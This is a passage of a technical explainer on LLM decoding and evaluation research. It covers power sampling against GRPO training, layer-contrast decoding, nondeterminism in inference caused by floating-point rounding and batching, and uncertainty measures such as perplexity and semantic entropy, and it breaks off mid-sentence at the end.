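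### Sampling without knowing the total

Nobody can add up p(x)^α over every possible text. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953, avoids the problem because it only compares two texts at a time, and the total cancels out. Karan and Du apply it as follows, with α = 4:

1. The program extends the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at temperature 0.25.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, at the same temperature.
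3. It calculates A = min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)]), where x is the current text, x′ is the rewritten one, and q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. It accepts the rewritten text with probability A and otherwise keeps the old one.
5. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. In the two-token example, suppose the current text is "ba" and a rewrite at temperature 0.5 gives "ab". The ratio of squared probabilities is 2.47 and the ratio of the q terms is 0.81. Their product is 2, so the program always accepts the move. It accepts the reverse move, from "ab" to "ba", half the time. If the program ran for long enough, its current text would be "ab" 55% of the time.

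The procedure needs no training or answer key, but it takes a lot of computation. For answers of 679 tokens, the average length in one test, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The number of tokens it generates grows with the square of the answer's length.

### The original results

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO. They also tested both on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

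| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

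Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and often beat it elsewhere. However, lowering the temperature alone provided 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained in the first row. The most impressive result is a lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO model did worse there than the model it started from. The lead therefore shows mainly that this training run went badly for programming.

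Power sampling also kept the model's answers varied. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B had several attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it solved more problems with power sampling than after GRPO training.

### A test on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling against stronger baselines. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and limited every method to 8,192 tokens.

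| Model and test | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the GRPO gain for the three models. On AIME, it was no better than greedy decoding. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the greedy score by 3.3 points, and the small differences between the base-model methods mean little. The gap between these methods and the trained models is more convincing because it appears in every row.

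Zhang and colleagues' results differ from Karan and Du's partly because their baselines differ. Karan and Du measured improvement from temperature 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured it from 0.6, which already provides much of the benefit of a lower temperature.

Longer answers may also have hurt the sampler. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks with ten rewrites each, so a block could be 512 tokens long instead of 192, with more text to get right in each rewrite. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with the sampler, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. More repetition is expected from a method that searches for very probable text. A higher token limit or more rewrites might help, but Zhang and colleagues tested only this configuration.

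### Faster samplers

Metropolis–Hastings is slow partly because each rewrite has to wait for the one before it. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that it took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary decoding. Their method generates many candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α and, at every token, multiplies each candidate's weight by Σ p(v)^α over the vocabulary. With α = 4, this factor is about 0.96 if one token has a probability of 0.99, and 0.008 if five tokens are equally likely. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops the others. The method took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding and was at least as accurate as Metropolis–Hastings in 13 of 16 comparisons.

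*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead samples several continuations of each candidate to estimate how promising it is, which takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

Other researchers kept the rewriting but changed where it happens. A random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, where a rewrite changes little. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, more often choose positions where the entropy has just jumped. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and after a jump the model is more likely to be choosing between options, such as two proof strategies. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also skip any block in which the entropy stays low. Their program ran up to 12.6 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings on the same software, with similar or better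 accuracy in most tests.

Zhou and colleagues did find gains on the 2026 AIME problems, where Qwen3-8B-Base scored 6.4% at temperature 0.25, 9.5% with the original sampler and 10.3% with theirs. They report no greedy score, and Zhang and colleagues got about 20% from the same model with ordinary sampling on the 2024 and 2025 problems. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the problems, prompts and length limits differed, but a low starting point leaves more room for a sampler to help.

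### Is the target itself useful?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these programs do not actually sample from p^α. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight candidates still had a significant effect. By the end, all the surviving texts shared six beginnings. At high α, Metropolis–Hastings accepted almost only texts more probable than the current one, so it moved towards one good answer instead of exploring several.

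If so, a simple search for probable text should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 answers at low temperature, keeping and copying the four most probable every 64 tokens. This scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

They then fine-tuned models to match p^α directly, which avoids the sampling problem. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH-500, the best result of any method they tried on it, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. Short texts have an advantage, as in beam search without a length correction, and a high α magnifies this advantage. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten more tokens multiply p by 0.35 but p⁴ by only 0.015. The earlier samplers had avoided this collapse because they did not reach their target, p^α.

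Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that careful rewriting still works better than simple selection. When both methods generated roughly the same number of tokens, their sampler outperformed picking the most probable of several low-temperature answers in five of six comparisons. Power sampling can therefore be a good search method even if p^α poorly describes what a reasoner should produce.

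Probable text is also not necessarily correct. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that adding power sampling before a majority vote lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues also asked where in an answer GRPO helps. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version side by side on the same growing text. They sampled each token from the base model at temperature 0.6, except where the two models had different most probable next tokens. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they used the trained model's most probable token.

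They generated 16 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, or 1,920 answers per method.

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy | Share of the GRPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 192 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 254 | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token where the two differ | 283 | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token where the two differ | 354 | 18.4% | 90.5% |
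| Trained model | 371 | 19.3% | 100% |

The last column shows each method's additional correct answers as a share of the trained model's additional 179. For the borrowed tokens, this is 162/179, or 90.5% (95% interval: 77.0% to 108.6%). Zhang and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the problems with replacement 10,000 times and recomputing the share each time. The share can exceed 100% because the borrowed tokens do better than the trained model in some of these samples. They trained each model only once, so the interval reflects variation in the choice of problems but not between training runs.

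The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and every answer with borrowed tokens began with that word. The effect of this one word is striking but uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give no interval for the 35%, and forcing "Alright, I" recovered only about 17%. The base model's accuracy also varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The benefit of the later tokens is better established. They added 5.2 points beyond the opening word, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

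Borrowing 4% of tokens still meant about 250 per answer, and each one changed the text that the base model had to continue. At most of the other positions, the trained model would probably have written the same token anyway. Average answer length rose from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504. With an average this long, some answers must have been cut off at the 8,192-token limit, so a higher limit could change the size of the gain.

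The borrowed tokens were mostly ordinary words. Words like "Wait" were rare, and forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. The base model's entropy predicted well where the two models' probabilities differed most, with an AUROC of about 0.95. It is therefore fairly easy to find where to intervene, and the trained model contributes the choice of token there. The experiment is useful for locating the gain, but it can't replace training because the program has to run the trained model at every token.

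### Contrasting a model's layers

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues introduced DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), a decoding method aimed at facts rather than reasoning. They assumed that factual knowledge enters a model's predictions mainly in the later layers. If so, a token whose probability rises sharply between an early layer and the last one should be more trustworthy than one that was probable all along.

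DoLa uses the logit lens to obtain next-token probabilities from an early layer, q_early, and scores each token by

log(q_last / q_early)

For each token position, the method picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. It excludes tokens that are much less likely than the last layer's top token, because a token's probability can grow by a large factor between the two layers and still be tiny.

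Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The last layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, while the early layer gave them 0.25 and 0.05. DoLa chooses "Canberra" because its probability grew eightfold, while that of "Sydney" only doubled.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama model, which the original study had used, from 26% to 32%. Pythia gained three points on TruthfulQA but lost three on another test of factual accuracy. Llama 3 did not improve, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. The researchers also found that right and wrong answers tend to become probable at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers gives little information about which answer is right.

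Later work has tried to fix DoLa by changing what it compares. *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa's early layer offered no useful contrast in Llama 3.1 8B. It instead gets the contrast by skipping eight of the middle layers and running the rest of the model. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the early layer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and found no meaningful net gain. One version corrected 22 of Mistral 7B's errors but made 16 of its correct answers wrong. Layer contrast is therefore not a reliable way to recover facts that a model appears to have missed.

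### What would count as a new ability?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanding a model's ability as training it to solve a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. If both models can solve the problem but the trained one does so more often, training has only improved efficiency. Taken literally, this definition of expansion is almost impossible to meet, because softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any solution. In practice, researchers compare the models after a large but finite number of attempts.

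In a larger run by Zhang and colleagues, the trained Qwen3-4B solved 19.8% of the AIME problems with one attempt, compared with 10.3% for the base model. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 and concluded that training mainly increases the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this for easier problems. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously failed under greedy decoding, but the untrained model also solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

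Allowing hundreds of attempts can make a base model look more able than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answer, so some of the base model's successes may not come from sound reasoning.

There is also some evidence that training can add ability. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because no attempt is better than average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore had a teacher help with a few problems that were slightly too hard for the model. This improved the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But the teacher supplied outside information, so the improvement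 cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

The results with borrowed tokens suggest the same. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two Qwen3-4B models solved 67.5% of the problems, more than either model alone. It beat the trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0), but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. The trained model's choices may therefore be useful on problems it rarely solves itself.

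Someone who needs one good answer to a hard problem and cannot check many attempts will care more about first-attempt accuracy than about this distinction. None of the decoding rules that Zhang and colleagues tested on AIME closed the gap in first-attempt accuracy without using the trained model. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained for no more than 500 steps, so it is still unknown whether the much longer training of leading reasoning models adds abilities that sampling could not bring out.

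## Does the same model give the same answer twice?

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

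Researchers can trace such variation to the arithmetic when the model is open, but an outsider using a closed model could not tell it from an unannounced update.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions only approximately. BF16, a common 16-bit format for open models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 10 digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. The program rounds after each addition, which means that the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

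(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1

In the second line, each small number is less than half a step, so rounding removes it. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

A model computes most of its numbers by adding up thousands of products, and a processor shares this work among many cores. When a server handles many requests together (a batch), each core can compute whole sums. When there are only a few requests, the program may split each sum into parts to keep all the cores busy, then add the partial totals. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

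Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but rejects it, because ordinary text generation does not use the operations that would make the order unpredictable. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one processor gave the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same batch would return the same texts, but users do not control which other requests are in the batch. Code is called batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the size of the batch.

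The type of processor can also affect the answer. NVIDIA's software chooses different routines for different processor models, and the processors' matrix units follow undocumented rounding rules that vary between generations, according to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

There seems to be no general rule about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found slightly more with small batches, while *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found more with large ones. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that batch size had almost no effect on the typical size of the differences. It also found that the differences can happen to vanish at a particular text length. For one small Qwen model, running a text in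 a batch of 32 changed none of the results when the text was 384 tokens long, but more than half of them when it was 288 tokens long. A laboratory that tested only 384-token texts would wrongly conclude that its setup was deterministic.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A rounding error changes the output of greedy decoding only if it reverses the order of the two leading tokens. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs of the same question separated:

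| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

In the first run, the two logits differ by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step in one of them would explain the change. Cooper and colleagues also found a median gap of 0.125 at the first token that differed between processors.

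Such near-ties are uncommon, but a long answer has many positions where one can occur. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran texts through a model with half a billion parameters, singly and in batches of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. At the BF16 rate of about 1%, the chance of at least one change within 100 tokens is about 63%. The test used existing texts rather than the model's own answers, and larger models may be more stable.

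Once two answers differ at one token, the model continues each from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers with Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

### Twelve ways to run the same test

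Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores. They ran four open models with greedy decoding on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and three sets of programming problems. Each test ran in 12 settings, which combined two types of NVIDIA processor (L40S and A100), two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated everything in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings on AIME 2024. For length, it gives the average of the standard deviations for each problem.

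| Model | Accuracy, in points: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 | Length, in tokens: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models and could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. In BF16, the first model's answers to the same problem began to differ after 46 tokens on average, leaving thousands of tokens in which they could diverge further.

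Yuan and colleagues describe these results as variations of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so they understate the gap between the extremes. If 12 accuracy values have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart, which means the best setting solved at least six more of the 30 AIME problems than the worst. By the same reasoning, the shortest and longest answers to a problem differed by at least 17,600 tokens on average.

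AIME is also an extreme case because it has so few problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The BF16 variation is still large enough to make a one-point improvement from a single run unconvincing. Even in FP32, between 24% and 30% of the reasoning models' answers to the hardest programming problems differed somewhere, though usually after thousands of tokens.

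### Remedies and what they cost

Running the model in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of answers still differed.

Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on three types of processor, with three models and four benchmarks. In ordinary BF16, the text differed between processors for 31% to 100% of problems. With LayerCast, it differed for at most 0.51%. More precision cannot bring this to zero. The share of positions with a gap below a small value is roughly proportional to that value, so making the errors ten times smaller still leaves about a tenth as many changed tokens. Their method, ReproFuse, also computes in FP32 but fixes the order of addition in the main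 matrix multiplications. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, and only one problem still produced different texts. They traced that difference to the attention code, which ReproFuse does not change.

Batch-invariant code keeps the order of operations constant without raising the precision. With it, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts about Feynman. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard code and 55 seconds with batch-invariant code, which fell to 42 after the researchers improved the attention code. The inference engine SGLang now has a deterministic mode based on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes, and vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists supported processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Identical output is not guaranteed across different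 types of processor.

Guaranteeing a deterministic answer to one request can also slow down requests that don't need the guarantee. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests required a deterministic answer, SGLang's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in fixed-size blocks, and rolls back whenever the two versions disagree. More than half of the requests never needed a rollback.

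Yuan and colleagues recommend that anyone with enough computing time instead sample many answers at a positive temperature and report the mean accuracy, average length and error bars. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation across six settings was 1.7 points when averaging 16 sampled answers per AIME problem and 0.4 when averaging 64. With 64 answers, FP32 was no steadier, at 0.7 points, so most of the remaining variation probably came from sampling. Averaging seems to me the best way to measure ability, since it doesn't depend on special code. However, it can't reproduce a particular answer, which someone debugging a program or auditing a decision needs to do.

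### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same processor. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit. Switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

Two versions of a model can have similar average scores but solve different problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 27 of 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 9 were solved only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, even though both versions were perfectly repeatable. The effect was smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was right about 66% of the time in its usual chat format, with only 2% of its answers changing between right and wrong.

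Different texts often produce the same result. On a set of programming problems, the two versions of Qwen wrote identical code only 26.2% of the time, but their code passed or failed the same tests on 97.6% of the problems. Whether a difference between formats matters therefore depends on whether a study is about the wording or the outcome.

### The case against deterministic answers

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making determinism the goal, because one fixed answer per prompt hides most of the model's distribution over answers. A model that gives a safe answer under greedy decoding may give a dangerous one in a small share of samples, and a test based on a single answer will miss this. Joshi and colleagues prefer distributional reproducibility, in which each kind of answer keeps the same frequency across sets of runs, and semantic stability,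 in which the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes.

This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant code, which does not require greedy decoding. In random sampling, a starting value called the seed determines the sequence of random numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed controls this source of variation, while deterministic code controls the numerical one. A researcher who does both can draw 1,000 different answers, and someone else can reproduce all of them.

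Rounding errors are also a poor way to explore a model's output distribution. "New York City" appeared in 8 of the 1,000 texts about Feynman because of the batches the server happened to form, and this frequency may not be close to the model's probability for those words. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise.

### Comparing results between laboratories

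Two laboratories with the same weights should expect small differences in the probabilities they record. Fu and colleagues ran four models 50 times per prompt on three NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei, with batches of 2 to 16. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the highest and lowest values were less than 0.01 percentage points apart. For roughly 1%, the difference reached 5 points. Nearly all the large differences occurred at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and softmax explains why. If a token's logit changes by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about

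p(1 − p) × δ

With δ = 0.125, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 3 percentage points, and a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.12 points. A difference of a point or two between laboratories on an uncertain token is therefore not evidence that one of them made a mistake.

Activations differ even when the texts match. Du and colleagues found that hidden states differed between BF16 and FP16 for every prompt, by about as much whether or not the texts matched. Small differences can also grow from layer to layer. In the one problem that ReproFuse did not fix, a discrepancy of about 0.00000006 in the first attention layer eventually changed a token. Laboratories should therefore compare activations within a tolerance instead of expecting them to be equal. Averages over many prompts, such as those used in a difference-of-means probe, are probably less affected by these differences than single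 activations are.

Running both copies of the model on the same stored text also helps. If each copy generates its own text, positions after the first differing token are no longer comparable, so Fu and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both discarded them. The prompts also need checking, because some templates change them. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and when a set of Cooper and colleagues' runs extended over two days, the date change alone caused up to 37.6% of the results to differ.

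Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use a simple control that other laboratories could adopt. They run each text alone twice, which should give identical numbers, and then once in a batch. The change in the last run measures the rounding noise of that setup. If an intervention on the activations changes the logits by no more than this, it may have had no real effect. Others can repeat the comparison only if a study reports the number format, the type and number of processors, the batch size, the software version and the exact tokens of the prompt.

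## How can uncertainty be measured from a model's probabilities?

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. To decide how much to rely on an answer, a user needs some measure of the model's uncertainty. With open weights, a researcher can calculate one from the probability the model assigns to every token.

A model's probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about the answer. When asked for the capital of France, a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is uncertain only about the wording, while one that splits it between "Paris" and "Lyon" is uncertain about the answer. A good measure should capture only uncertainty about the answer. However, no measure that uses only the model's own probabilities can reliably detect a confident error, such as giving nearly all the probability to "Lyon".

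### Measures for a single answer

The simplest measure is the sequence probability, which is the product of an answer's token probabilities. Without a correction for length, it favours short answers, as it does in beam search. It also falls when the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" a probability of 0.45 each, it gives the answer Paris a total of 0.9, but the sequence probability of either text is only 0.45.

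For an answer of T tokens, the length-normalised probability, P^(1/T), removes the direct effect of length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is its inverse:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

A perplexity of 1 means that every token was certain, and a perplexity of 4 is what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over four tokens at each step. The weakness of both measures is that many easy tokens can hide the one that matters. In this example, a model gives the wrong capital of Australia, once as a single token and once in a sentence:

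| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | five of 0.98, one of 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.18 |

The full sentence looks far more certain, although the model is no surer of the city.

Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the chosen token. The entropy at position t is

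H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v)

summed over the vocabulary, and the measure is the average of H_t over the answer. For "eight", "six" and "four" with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83 nats. It would be 0 if one token were certain and 1.10 if all three were equally likely. But entropy also rises when the alternatives are synonyms, or when an answer could equally well begin with "Paris", "It" or "The".

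To compute P(True), a researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability of the token "True". This measures confidence in the answer's meaning rather than its wording. It works only if the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and a model that gives the wrong capital for Australia may also assign a high probability to "True" when shown that answer.

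### When perplexity favours the wrong text

Averaging over tokens causes particular trouble in long texts. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones under greedy decoding. They assume that it can copy some string confidently and correctly at any length, and prove that it must then fail on other strings in a way that perplexity barely registers:

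1. According to an earlier theorem, which covers most current transformers, changing a small enough share of the input changes the next-token probabilities only slightly, provided the last token stays the same.
2. In a long enough string, a single digit is a small enough share. If someone changes one digit, the model still writes the original string, which is now the wrong answer.
3. In the correct copy, only the changed digit has a low probability. Perplexity averages over all the digits, so the effect of that one digit shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

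Suppose the original string is 1,000 zeros and the new one is the same except that its last digit is 1. If the model gives zero a probability of 0.999 at every position, including the last, its wrong copy has a perplexity of 1.001 and the correct copy has a perplexity of 1.008. The scores are almost equal, with the wrong copy's slightly better.

The proof shows that such strings exist, but not how often similar cases occur in ordinary text. Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using strings of zeros with and without a final 1. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

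Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has confidence c in its answer, the logarithm of its perplexity on the correct answers is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with confidence 0.7 has a log-perplexity of 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time with confidence 0.99 has a worse log-perplexity, 0.93, and at that confidence would need 87% accuracy to match the first model. Perplexity penalizes the second model's unjustified confidence, which may be what a researcher wants, but this makes it a poor substitute for accuracy.

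Veličković and colleagues found the same conflict during training. They trained a transformer to predict whether strings of up to 16 digits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

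### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to set wording aside. Semantic entropy takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A second, smaller model checks each pair, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, P(C), and calculate the entropy over groups, −Σ P(C) log P(C).

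*HalluScan* (2026) estimates P(C) by counting. Suppose ten samples give these answers:

| Answer | Count | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | Paris |
| "Paris, I think" | 1 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 2 | Lyon |

The entropy over the four strings is

−(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.28 nats

and the entropy over the two meanings is

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50 nats

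The difference of 0.78 nats is the uncertainty about how to say "Paris". Another version, given in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), adds up the model's probabilities for the texts in each group instead of counting the texts. This requires token probabilities, while counting also works on closed models that don't provide them.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to a wide audience with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They claimed only that it detects confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

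The estimate depends on which answers are sampled. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that sorting answers into groups by meaning also discards degrees of similarity. "In 1912" implies "in the 1910s" but not the reverse, so the two count as different meanings even though they are compatible. Newer methods avoid this by measuring how similar each pair of answers is.

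High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate a problem, since ten different answers to "Name a French city" can all be right. Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to long answers, because two biographies can give the same birthplace but different dates. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time, sorting 25 sampled texts by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

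### The same error ten times

Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples is zero if all ten say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, just as it would be if all ten correctly said Canberra. This can happen even if the model sometimes gives other answers. A model that says "Sydney" 90% of the time has a 35% chance of saying it in all ten samples.

More samples would reveal the other 10%, but semantic entropy would still be low. Adding token probabilities does not help much either. *From Tokens to Semantics* combines them with a comparison of meanings across all the samples and still finds consistently confident errors difficult to identify. If a right and a wrong answer have the same probabilities, any formula based only on those probabilities must give them the same score. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as a reliable document or, possibly, the model's activations.

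### Calibration, Brier score and AUROC

Researchers use several scores to judge a measure of uncertainty, and the scores can disagree. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with accuracy. The researcher sorts n answers into bins by confidence and calculates

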